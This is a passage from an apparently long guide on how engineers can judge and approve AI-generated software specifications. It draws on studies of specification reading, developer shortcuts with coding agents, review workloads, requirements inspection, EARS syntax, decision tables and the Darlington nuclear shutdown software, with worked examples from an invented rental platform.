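Those experts could compare the Lean version with a conjecture that mathematicians had known since 1859. Loeffler and Stoll had also published their work on a formal statement, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have changed the statement to suit the proof. A specification has no such external statement, so the engineer can compare the rule about active leases only with the one-sentence need and the owners' answers.

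Trying to prove a theorem can also expose a mistake in its statement. The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so anyone who tried to prove it would fail and probably discover the slip. Buzzard regards Axiom's success in proving its statement as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Implementing a specification doesn't expose a wrong rule in this way, because software can follow the rule perfectly.

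The comparison does hold for clauses that exist only to achieve a result stated elsewhere in the specification. Suppose the specification requires a search for a misspelt address to find the right property, and then gives a formula for measuring how similar two addresses are. The engineer has to understand the requirement, just as the mathematician has to understand the theorem, but can judge the formula by its results.

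An engineer can reasonably approve a design they only partly understand if each part they don't understand meets one of two conditions. Either an error in that part would make a result they do understand come out wrong, or a named person who understands the part has approved it.

### Developers working beyond their own skill

Many professional developers already work at the limits of what they understand. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues invited 4,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey in August 2026. An optional question asked what AI now let them do at work that they couldn't do before. The researchers analysed 331 of the 355 responses. Three AI models sorted the answers into categories that two of the researchers had approved. A researcher who sorted 50 answers without seeing the models' output got largely the same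 results.

In 36.9% of the answers, developers described work that had previously been out of reach or not worth the effort. They include the 24.2%, about 80 people, who described work beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity. One mentioned building deployment pipelines, the automated steps that put new software into service, which they hadn't had the skills to do before. Another had been limited to the backend, the part of a system that users don't see, and now worked on whole systems.

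Much of this would break North Carolina's rule that engineers must be able to reproduce the work themselves, if the rule applied to these developers. The survey can't show whether the rule would have helped, because it recorded what developers thought they could do, not how well they did it. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond. The 24.2% also includes developers who had lacked only the time or staff for a task and may have understood it.

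Choudhuri and colleagues worry about developers who approve more and more while their judgement does not improve. They call such a developer a "hollow orchestrator", who keeps the role but can no longer follow the work. One respondent relied on knowledge of the subject to catch what the AI made up, and expected to miss more "as my own domain knowledge gets stale". The researchers advise developers to split work into pieces they can verify, which for a specification means judging it clause by clause.

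### A healthcare platform built without reading the code

Ferris and Bonilla studied the operator of a healthcare practice's software, who had to approve nearly everything without being able to read it. She had no formal training in software engineering and used coding agents to build a platform that handled notes, scheduling, payroll, access control and backups. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and went through six months of project records.

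The operator approved or revised each proposed approach before the agents implemented it. One agent wrote the code, another reviewed it in a fresh session, and she tried the result on a private copy of the platform. No change went live without her approval, and the agents could not reach live data. She relied on the project's tests only after they had caught deliberately recreated faults.

This worked well for anything she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she intended. The clearest failures occurred in what she couldn't see, such as whether a backup was usable. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running and raised no alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so it would have shown 100% if 90 out of 100 checks had passed and the other 10 had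 returned nothing. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with four outside sources of security requirements, and found a check for 69 of 84 items (82.1%). That coverage is impressive for an operator who couldn't have written the software, but it doesn't show whether the checks work, and the backups had monitors too. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots. The study had one operator and no comparison group, so it can't establish that her method reduced the number of faults.

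Her experience suggests that engineers can rely on a check in place of understanding only if it tests the result itself, such as a restored backup, and somebody will notice if it doesn't run.

### Sorting the clauses

An engineer can use four questions to sort the clauses of a specification into three groups: those they must understand, those they can check without understanding, and those that need another expert or a simpler replacement.

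- How much harm would a mistake in the clause do?
- Could the team undo the harm?
- Is the subject new to the team?
- Is there a cheap test whose right answer comes from outside the specification?

If a test would expose a mistake in a clause while the team could still fix it, the engineer can check the clause without understanding it. The more harm a mistake could do, the more convincing the test has to be. For a trivial clause, ordinary use of the software is enough, but if a mistake could injure someone, no easy test is convincing enough. Without an adequate test, somebody has to understand the clause. That can be the engineer if the subject is familiar or easy to learn. Otherwise, the team should find an expert or rewrite the clause until the engineer can understand it.

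The six clauses below are from an invented specification for the rental platform. The team in the example has built several websites but has never managed property.

| Clause | Harm if it is wrong | Can the team undo it? | New to the team? | Cheap outside test? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An owner cannot delete a property with an active lease. | Owners stay tied to buildings they have sold | Yes | Yes | No | Must understand |
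| A repair contractor can see the tenant's phone number until the job is closed. | Strangers keep private numbers | No | No | No | Must understand |
| Address search accepts any match with a trigram similarity of at least 0.3. | Some searches fail | Yes | Yes | Yes, real misspellings from past searches | Can check |
| The system backs up all records every night and keeps each backup for a year. | A breakdown destroys the records | Only before the breakdown | No | Yes, restoring a backup | Can check |
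| Six years after a lease ends, the system permanently erases the tenant's records. | The company loses evidence or breaks privacy law | No | Yes | No | Needs another expert |
| If two managers edit a lease at once, the system merges their changes with a conflict-free replicated data type. | A lease has terms that nobody chose | Only if someone notices | Yes | No, faults may need rare timing | Must be simpler |

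The clauses on deletion and phone numbers are the easiest to read, so they are easy to approve too quickly. Naur's three abilities can be used to test whether the engineer has understood them. For the deletion rule, the engineer should be able to say whether a lease that starts next month counts as active, why the system blocks the deletion instead of giving a warning, and what would have to change if owners could transfer a property to a buyer. Explaining this to a colleague without looking at the text is a good guard against the illusion of explanatory depth. Explaining the phone number clause in the same way soon raises the question of what happens when nobody remembers to close a job.

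The search clause looks harder, but the engineer needs to understand less of it. Trigram similarity measures how many three-letter sequences two pieces of text share. The engineer doesn't need to know why the limit is 0.3, because staff can take a hundred misspelt addresses from past searches and see whether the right properties come up. The team can test the backups by restoring one onto a spare machine and looking for last week's leases, which shows whether the data can be recovered. Checking only that the nightly job finished would repeat the mistake made in monitoring the healthcare platform.

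A lawyer has to confirm the six-year period for tenants' records, but the engineer can make the clause less dangerous by having the system hide the records for 90 days before erasing them, if the lawyer agrees to the extra time. If a fault in the erasing job selected the wrong records, they could then be restored during those 90 days.

The clause on simultaneous edits is a good candidate for simplification. A conflict-free replicated data type stores data so that the system can automatically combine copies that people changed separately. If one manager lowers the rent in return for a longer lease while another shortens the lease, the merged version could have both the lower rent and the shorter lease. The team could instead require the second person to read the newer version before saving. That is slightly less convenient, but the engineer understands it and two colleagues can try it out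 in a few minutes.

Someone who sorts clauses one at a time can miss how they affect each other. Under the table's rules, the system erases a tenant's records after six years, but copies remain in the backups for up to another year. The restored backup would pass its test and the lawyer might approve the six-year period, but the company could still be keeping data it had promised to erase. So somebody has to understand how all the clauses that affect the same data fit together, even if they leave the details of some clauses to others.

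The engineer may also put a clause in the wrong group because it looks more familiar than it is. A second person can sort the clauses separately, and where the two disagree, the team should use the more demanding group. A clause may also need to move to a different group later. If someone reuses the address formula to find tenants who have registered twice, a bad match could merge two people's records, and testing the formula on a hundred misspelt addresses would no longer be enough.

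## How well people find faults by reading a specification

Careful reading is the obvious way for an engineer to understand a clause, but few researchers have measured how well it works. In the most direct experiment, people judged short specifications for a simple game and got fewer than half right.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Researchers in formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems, often claim that people can understand what a robot will do by reading its rules in formal logic. Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (*STL*, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None had tested the claims on anyone except their authors, so Siu and colleagues ran a test with 62 adults, recruiting volunteers from the general public and inviting formal methods research groups.

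Each participant learned the rules of the game and the notation, answered practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case showed a grid with a blue team, a flag and sometimes red opponents, who never moved. Blue won by fetching the flag and bringing it home without running into a red player. Next to the grid was a specification, a set of rules about where blue could be and when. Participants had to decide whether blue would always win by following those rules. There were three possible answers:

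- The specification is valid, because every plan that follows the rules wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can follow the rules.
- It is invalid, because some plan follows the rules and still lets blue lose.

In a capture-the-flag game, a specification that sounds sensible might require blue to reach the flag within ten steps and be home within twenty. A plan that takes the safe route meets these requirements and wins. But the specification doesn't mention the red player in the corridor, so a plan that goes through the corridor also meets them, and blue loses. Following the specification therefore doesn't guarantee that blue wins.

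On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would have given about 33%. However, half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored 50% on average.

Participants were right much more often than wrong about valid specifications. The reverse was true for specifications that let blue lose, which permit the kind of harmful outcome an approver is supposed to catch.

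Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident in their answers, and about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Reviewers who reread the clauses they feel unsure about may therefore miss faults in the clauses they feel sure about.

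The symbols were probably not the only difficulty. Some cases gave the rules in indented English, which participants preferred, but they did not score significantly better with it.

### Looking for one good outcome

Siu and colleagues call this pattern affirmation bias, the tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is. They cite earlier psychological research in which people took longer to process negative information than positive, and tended to avoid the extra effort. They also suggest that participants may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped once they found it, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

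If that is what happened, participants answered an easier question than the one they were asked. A winning plan shows only that the rules allow blue to win. To show that a specification is valid, a reader has to rule out every losing plan, but one losing plan is enough to show that it is invalid, so it makes sense to look for failures.

The rental platform's specification lets a repair contractor see the tenant's phone number until the job is closed. A reader checking whether this rule works will imagine a contractor who calls the tenant, mends the boiler and closes the job. The number then disappears, so the rule looks fine. A reader looking for failures will ask how a contractor could follow the rule and still have the number a year later. The contractor could forget to close the job, reopen it, or take on a small second job for the same tenant and never finish it. The specification may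 not prevent any of these.

### Misreading the logic itself

Readers can also misunderstand what a rule says. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying this after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it, though some of the audience knew the notation.

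The team surveyed students in an applied logic course and 29 researchers who had used the notation before. When translating short formulas into English, the researchers were wrong in 15% of their answers and the students in 23% to 24%. Both groups made more mistakes when translating English into formulas, with the researchers wrong 28% of the time and the students 47%.

Many of the mistakes involved "until". In this logic, "red until green" means that the red light stays on until the green light comes on, and that the green light does come on at some point. Nine of the 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud thought at least once that the red light could stay on for ever. Others mistakenly thought that the red light had to go off when the green one came on. Some participants also overlooked a missing "always". Without that word, a rule such as "if the red light is on, it will be on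 again three steps later" applies only to the first moment, but they read it as applying throughout.

The phone number rule also contains an "until". In English, the rule doesn't require the job ever to close. If a model translated it into temporal logic with the standard "until", the formula would require the job to close eventually, which the software can't guarantee because it depends on the contractor. An engineer who compared the two versions could easily miss the difference.

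Misreadings alone probably don't explain the low scores in the flag game, because plain English didn't help much there, and Greenman and colleagues found that people read short formulas fairly well. Working out everything that a set of rules permits seems harder than understanding each rule. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different participants and tasks.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed Greenman's data on an easier task, judging whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Correct answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every set of cases except one, in which the sequence did not satisfy the formula.

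### A second experiment did not find the bias

In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, valid and invalid. One group simply answered. The other two groups had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, the software rejected any route that broke the rules.

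| Group | Mean accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without having to draw routes | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy averaged 65% overall, compared with 50% for guessing. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time and had no clear benefit, since the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. However, each group had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement.

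Hurley and colleagues also found no significant difference between valid and invalid specifications, so they did not reproduce the large affirmation bias found in a closely related experiment. Siu and colleagues point to similar biases in older research on Z, another specification language, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke. Teams should take the risk of this bias seriously, but nobody knows how strong it is in ordinary software reviews.

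In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes people drew broke the rules. But on invalid specifications, people who wrongly answered "valid" were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn routes that followed the rules. They could apply the rules and still not see what else the rules allowed. Similarly, a reviewer asked for three examples of the software working correctly could provide them and still not see what else the specification allows.

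One participant had a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. If the rules made that impossible, the participant checked whether the robot could still fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, and testing whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who do this professionally, are better at it.

### From a game to a software specification

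These experiments were harder in several ways than an engineer's review. The participants had only just learned the task, and many had never seen formal logic before. An engineer usually knows the product, reads mostly prose, and can come back to a clause the next day or ask a colleague about it.

In other ways the participants had it easier. They knew exactly what counted as winning, whereas the engineer may first have to find out whether owners want sold buildings to disappear from their lists. The specifications were also tiny, with 17 to 49 symbols in the first experiment, while an AI tool can produce pages of requirements for one feature. So neither 45% nor 65% is a usable estimate of the share of faults an engineer will catch.

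In a more recent experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked 34 computer engineering students to inspect requirements for two video games, written in ordinary prose. One document had 40 requirements, 21 of them with problems that were either added deliberately or already there, such as vague pronouns, weak verbs and contradictory numbers. The other had 39 requirements and 19 such problems. Each student inspected one document with help from ChatGPT and one without.

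The students identified the problems less accurately with ChatGPT than without it, and they didn't finish significantly faster. They generally did better in the second session, but those who had started with ChatGPT improved less. The students were beginners and used models that are now old (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), so a current model might well help an experienced engineer. The experiment also tested only for problems visible in the text, so a clear and consistent rule that nobody wanted, such as the one about active leases, would not have counted as a problem.

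Other recent studies ask people for their opinion of a specification rather than test whether they can find its faults. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated formal specifications that different tools had generated for 14 functions. They rated those from the paper's own tool about as highly as the reference versions. This suggests that generated specifications can look as good as correct ones, but it doesn't show whether the students would have noticed a fault. Lahiri describes an evaluation in which automated measures found three mislabelled and two inconsistent specifications that the specialists labelling them had missed. All five errors came from copying and pasting.

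### Four shortcuts that developers take

At work, people often don't read everything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, most of them very experienced, who regularly used coding agents. The developers described four shortcuts for reviewing an agent's finished work. The last column gives invented examples of how each shortcut could go wrong on the rental platform.

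| Shortcut | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Review the plan in place of the code | The agent did what the plan says | The plan hides deleted records from users, but the code erases them. |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests cover everything people want | The tests confirm that the software refuses to delete a sold building with tenants. |
| Skim the output, summaries and explanations for signs of trouble | A serious fault will stand out | The phone number rule looks normal, so nobody asks about jobs that stay open. |
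| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent is reliable where the developer cannot judge | Nobody asks a lawyer whether six years is the right period for keeping tenants' records. |

One developer said that only the result mattered, and looked at the plan but did not follow what the agent did between the plan and the result. Another thought that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests fully captured what the product manager or designer wanted. That is true, but the whole problem then becomes getting the tests and the specification right. An approver's reading of the plan matters more when colleagues will review the plan but skip the code.

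The fourth shortcut is the most worrying for a specification, because it removes scrutiny where the engineer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers were similar. Such agreement is some evidence, but two models trained on similar data can easily make the same mistake.

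Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers take the shortcuts out of necessity rather than laziness, since agents produce more than anyone can examine in full, and every correction may mean rereading the whole result. At least one developer still read and approved every line, because coworkers relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

The interviews show that these habits exist, but not how common they are or how many faults people miss because of them. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were much less capable than they are now. Better agents usually make each shortcut safer, but people also see fewer mistakes that remind them to check.

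### More to review and fewer comments

Company records give a better idea of the volume. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

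The company reached its goal after ten months. By then, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

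Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment therefore fell from about 44% to 31%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Those reviewers may have read the changes and had nothing to say. But the pull requests had also become longer, so each one probably received less attention than before.

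Code quality showed no sharp drop. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of quick fixes. But these measures miss many defects, as He and colleagues point out.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source, AI-related projects on GitHub from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show traces. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a small number of very productive contributors may account for most of it. The review rate was below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators".

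All these figures are about code. People may find faults more easily in specifications, since these are shorter than the software built from them and a team may need only one per feature. But a model can lengthen a specification as easily as it can write code, and an engineer with four long specifications to approve in a morning will probably skim them.

### Reading for one kind of fault at a time

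Before AI, researchers looked for ways to help people find faults in requirements. In the best-known experiment, published in 1995, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili split 48 computer science graduate students into teams of three, and each team inspected two requirements documents. Some reviewers used no particular method and some used a general checklist. Others each received a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent data, so that together the team covered several classes.

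Reviewers who followed a specific procedure found roughly 35% more faults than those who used a general checklist or no method. They were better at finding the faults their procedure covered, and no worse at finding the rest. The general checklist was no better than having no method. Meetings to collect the faults did not help overall, because teams found some new faults but failed to record about as many that reviewers had already found alone.

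The result is encouraging, but later studies disagree about it. Porter and Votta found a similar benefit among professional developers. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio repeated the student experiment in Italy in 1997 and found no benefit from the specific procedures, although they confirmed that the meetings did not help.

The finding about checklists matters because checklists are so common in AI tools. An entry such as "Are the requirements complete?" names a kind of fault but doesn't tell the reader how to find one. A procedure for finding missing permissions would have the reader list every kind of data and every kind of user in the specification, then look for the rule that covers each pair. On the rental platform, the reader would soon ask whether a new tenant can see the previous tenant's repair history. Following the procedure takes longer than ticking a box, but it makes a missing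 rule hard to overlook.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Independent derivation, in which reviewers decide what a rule should be before they read it, is also a form of cognitive forcing. Psychologists use this term for arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three forms of cognitive forcing with 199 participants, who had to replace ingredients in meals to make them healthier. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants either gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, had to wait for the suggestion, or saw it only if they asked. Together, these versions significantly reduced overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output, compared with versions that showed the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

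The comparison combined all three versions, so it doesn't show how much answering first helps by itself. Choosing an ingredient is also much simpler than judging a specification. People gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance the most, so if a team lets each engineer choose how to review, few may choose a similar method.

The route-drawing experiment suggests that extra effort alone may not be enough for readers to find faults. They probably have to put that effort into something that could change their minds, such as writing down an answer in advance.

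### Steps for reading a specification

These steps combine the methods above. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on AI-written specifications, but it is a reasonable starting point, and a team can drop any step that never helps it find a fault.

1. Before opening the draft, read only the stated need. Write down five situations that the software will have to handle and what should happen in each. At least two should be situations in which something goes wrong or a person behaves unexpectedly. For the rental platform, one might be a contractor who never closes a job.

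2. Compare these answers with the draft. Where they differ, ask the people who want the software before changing either version. The model may have thought of something the engineer missed.

3. Read the draft several times, each time for one kind of fault. Useful kinds are missing permissions, situations that no rule covers, rules that contradict each other, and time limits that may never end. If several people are available, give each of them a different kind and have them write down their findings separately.

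4. For each rule that could do serious harm, try to cause the harm without breaking any rule. Pretend to be a careless contractor, a landlord in a dispute or a tenant who has moved out. Set a time for this, perhaps 15 minutes per rule, and record the attempts that failed as well as those that succeeded.

5. Mark every clause that seems acceptable only because the AI probably knows the subject better, and add it to the group that needs another expert.

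6. Ask an AI system for its criticisms only after finishing these steps. The engineer then has an independent list to compare with the model's, and gets some practice at finding faults without help.

This might take an hour or two for a two-page specification. If the engineer can't get through a longer draft at this pace in the time available, they should have the model shorten it or split the feature into smaller parts rather than skim and approve the remaining pages. When a new draft arrives, the engineer should compare it with the old one line by line, because a model asked to correct one rule may also have changed others.

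The engineer can reuse the five situations from the first step on later drafts. They are most useful if the model never sees them. Once they are in the prompt, the model can write a rule for each, and handling all five is no longer much evidence that the specification handles situations nobody wrote down.

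## Writing the specification in a form people can judge

A specification written in paragraphs seldom lists the possible situations, so a reader looking for ones that no rule covers has to work out the list alone. A model can rewrite the same rules in another form within a minute, which lets the engineer ask for the form that makes a particular kind of fault easiest to see.

### Sentences with a fixed pattern

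Kiro's "WHEN … THE SYSTEM SHALL" sentences follow a syntax called EARS, which four engineers at the engine maker Rolls-Royce published in 2009. In *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues argued that free prose is too imprecise for requirements, and that mistakes in it spread to the more detailed documents engineers derive from it. But they were also wary of replacing prose with diagrams or formulas, because whoever translates the requirements may introduce new mistakes.

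EARS uses ordinary language but restricts sentence structure. The keywords below come from LLM-Coding's *EARS-Requirements*, an online summary of the method. The requirements are invented for the rental platform.

| When the requirement applies | Keyword | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always | None | The system shall record who deleted a property. |
| After an event | When | When a contractor closes a repair job, the system shall hide the tenant's phone number from the contractor. |
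| During a state | While | While a repair job is open, the system shall show the contractor the tenant's phone number. |
| If something goes wrong | If, then | If a repair job has been open for 60 days, then the system shall hide the phone number and alert the manager. |
| Only with an optional feature | Where | Where an owner has bought the accounting module, the system shall export rent payments to it. |

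Writers can also combine the keywords: "While a property has an active lease, when the owner asks to delete it, the system shall refuse."

A reviewer can count these patterns to find gaps. A specification with twenty "when" sentences and no "if … then" probably describes only what happens when everything goes well. For every "while", the reviewer can ask what ends the state, which is why the 60-day rule is useful. A similar template in Glinz's university course *Requirements Engineering I* (2020) ends with an optional restriction, such as unlocking a turnstile "within 100 ms". A reviewer can look for sentences that need a time limit and lack one.

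The argument for EARS is about writing requirements, and it doesn't show that reviewers find more faults in requirements written this way. Even the faulty lease rule fits the syntax. EARS sentences also stand alone, so a reader can approve each one without noticing a case that none of them covers.

### A table with an empty row

Suppose an online shop's specification says this about refunds:

> Refund the customer if the request is under the limit and not flagged for fraud. Send the request to manual review if it is flagged. Reject it if it is over the limit, unflagged and from a new account.

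An account is new if it is at most 30 days old. The rule may not cover every case, even though it includes conditions for paying, investigating and refusing. The result depends on three yes-or-no facts, which can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. A decision table gives each combination a row.

| Over the limit? | Flagged for fraud? | Account older than 30 days? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Refund |
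| No | No | Yes | Refund |
| No | Yes | No | Manual review |
| No | Yes | Yes | Manual review |
| Yes | Yes | No | Manual review |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Manual review |
| Yes | No | No | Reject |
| Yes | No | Yes | **No rule** |

The refund sentence covers two cases, the manual-review sentence covers four, and the rejection sentence covers one. None of them covers a large, unflagged request from an established customer, but a model that writes the software will still handle that case somehow. It might refund the customer, because the rule rejects only new accounts, or reject the request, because the rule refunds only small amounts. The table doesn't show which is right, so the engineer has to ask whoever is responsible for the shop's refund policy.

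Wassyng and Lawford, in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, describe two checks for tables like this. The first checks that no two conditions can be true together, which finds rules that overlap and might conflict. The second checks that at least one condition is always true, which finds cases that no rule covers. The refund rule passes the first check but fails the second. A short program can run both, so the engineer doesn't have to rely on the model to count correctly.

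The engineer should tell the model to leave a row blank if the prose doesn't determine the outcome. Otherwise the model may add "in all other cases, reject", which passes both checks and hides the fact that nobody decided those cases.

A table also covers only the facts in its columns, and this one has no column for whether the customer returned the goods. Its first column also hides a second gap in the prose, which has rules for requests under and over the limit but none for a request of exactly the limit. The column's yes-or-no question forces that request into one of the two answers. Adding columns soon becomes impractical because each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of rows, so ten facts would need 1,024 rows.

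### Shutdown software that regulators could not approve

Engineers used tables on a much larger scale at the Darlington nuclear power station, east of Toronto. Each of its four reactors has two independent shutdown systems, one that drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. According to *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011), these were the first safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant to run on software, and the regulator had no experience of judging any.

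Testing alone could not reassure the regulator. If a containment building withstands a high pressure, engineers can expect it to withstand lower ones. But Asmis, who ran the regulator's division that dealt with the software, points out in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* that software can pass two tests with very similar inputs and fail on an input between them.

The regulator hired the software researcher David Parnas in 1987. The fullest account of what followed is by Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, who interviewed both sides. Parnas concluded that the documents were too poor for anyone to review the software properly, and recommended redesigning it. The station's operator, Ontario Hydro, and the reactor's developer, AECL, refused, because they thought that rewriting code with a good record would add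 risk. In 1989 they accepted Parnas's proposal for inspecting the existing code instead. It had four steps:

1. Ontario Hydro and AECL wrote down in tables what each shutdown system had to do, based on the existing documents and on experts' knowledge of the reactors.
2. A team of analysts read the code and made a table for each small part of the program, showing how its outputs depended on its inputs and leaving out everything in between.
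3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and examined every mathematical difference.
4. The companies presented the results to the regulator in a walkthrough led by an independent consultant.

The inspections began in August 1989, and the regulator licensed the station for full power in February 1990. In his lecture slides *Document Driven Testing and Inspection*, Parnas (2005) reports that the inspection found 218 discrepancies in software that had undergone six years of careful testing. Most did not affect safety, and the companies changed the code only where they saw a safety concern. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that one was a major error caused by an ambiguous document. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that the software's quality was already adequate without the tables, and that they needed the tables only to get the licence.

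The work took an estimated 35 person-years and filled 25 thick binders for each shutdown system. It accounted for about a quarter of the shutdown computers' C$16 million cost. The delay was far more expensive. The software problems held up the licence for at least two or three months, and each month cost Ontario Hydro C$20 million in interest. Even then, the regulator accepted the software only temporarily and required a redesign that would be easier to change safely.

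Some of the people who did the work thought it wasn't worth the money. In the talk *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, a retired engineer from the verification team, puts the cost at more than $30 million "with no increase in safety". In one of Kelly's examples, 34 working lines of code became about 21 pages of tables. Kelly also complains that the teams focused on whether the software met its requirements and neglected whether it met its objectives.

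That complaint limits what someone who approves specifications can learn from Darlington. Most of the money went on comparing code with requirements, rather than on the requirements themselves. Parnas and Lawford acknowledge in *The Role of Inspection in Software Quality Assurance* that even mathematical requirements may fail to capture what the customer wants, so people have to inspect those too.

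The first step is the relevant one, and the people involved generally thought it worthwhile. A reviewer for the regulator found the tables much easier to understand than the earlier mixture of English and program-like notation. The tables took longer to write because the writers had to make decisions they could avoid in prose. People at Ontario Hydro and AECL said the old text was easier to skim, but the tables gave them a far better understanding. Learning to use the tables well took a couple of months.

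These are opinions from people who had spent a year on the method. No second group spent 35 person-years studying the prose, so we can't tell from Darlington how many of the discrepancies were found because of the tables and how many because skilled people finally looked closely.

### How the tables became readable

When Ontario Hydro tried to use the 1989 tables to present requirements to its nuclear experts, the experts found them "close to unreadable". A single cell could contain several nested conditions, full of symbols that marked each variable's type. Wassyng and Lawford report that the software teams made the tables acceptable by turning them sideways so that people could read from left to right, removing most of the symbols, and replacing long conditions with ordinary phrases.

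A separate table defined each phrase. For example, one table selects the reactor power level at which the system shuts the reactor down. It includes the phrase "NOP Abnormal 1 setpoint is requested", which refers to one of the possible levels. An operator requests that level with one button and cancels it with another. A reader of the main table might never wonder what happens if somebody presses both buttons, but the phrase's own table has a row for that case, and the system treats it as a request.

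The same method would improve the refund table. To define "flagged for fraud", somebody has to decide whether a flag expires, who can remove it, and what the shop does when the fraud check is down. These decisions can go in a separate table so that the main one doesn't get longer.

Exact notation did not prevent every misunderstanding. The Darlington requirements set a timing tolerance for some calculations but not for others that depended on them. One group concluded that the dependent calculations could be as slow as the designers liked, and another concluded that they had no tolerance at all. Both groups cited the precision of the mathematics to support their reading, and the finished design differed significantly from what the verifiers expected.

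### Pairs of examples

Examples make a rule concrete. In *Structured-Prompt-Driven Development (SPDD)*, Zhang and Xia (2026) of Thoughtworks have the model write each acceptance criterion as a situation, an event and a result, with specific numbers. Their example is a billing system for an AI service that charges by the token, a small unit of text. A customer with 100,000 free tokens a month has used 90,000 and now uses 30,000 more, at a price of $0.01 per thousand. The first 10,000 are free, so the other 20,000 cost $0.20. A reader can check the arithmetic and see from it that the free allowance applies before the charge.

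An example of correct behaviour shows only that the rule works once. To find out where the rule stops, the engineer can ask for a second example that differs in one important fact and should have the opposite result. The phone number rule might have this pair:

- **Allowed:** The boiler is still broken. The contractor looks up the tenant's number to arrange a visit.
- **Forbidden:** The contractor repaired the boiler in March but never closed the job. In June, the contractor looks up the number.

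The draft rule fails the second example because the job is still open in June. A model that takes its forbidden examples from the rule will not produce this one, so the engineer should also ask it for examples of behaviour that the rules permit but a tenant, an owner or a contractor might object to. Forbidden behaviour has a fixed place in Zhang and Xia's template, in a section called "Safeguards" for limits that the software must never break.

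Siu and colleagues recommend showing people examples of what a specification permits. To avoid affirmation bias, they also suggest having people choose the valid specification from several instead of judging whether a single one is valid. They did not test either idea. For the lease rule, a model could offer three versions and describe what each does with a sold building. One version would refuse the deletion, one would warn the owner, and one would hide the property but keep its leases. The engineer then has to think about how the versions differ. The choices should include "none of these", since all three may be wrong.

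Examples cover only the cases they describe, so they work best next to a table or a general rule. The team can also reuse the examples as tests.

### Putting formulas into plain language

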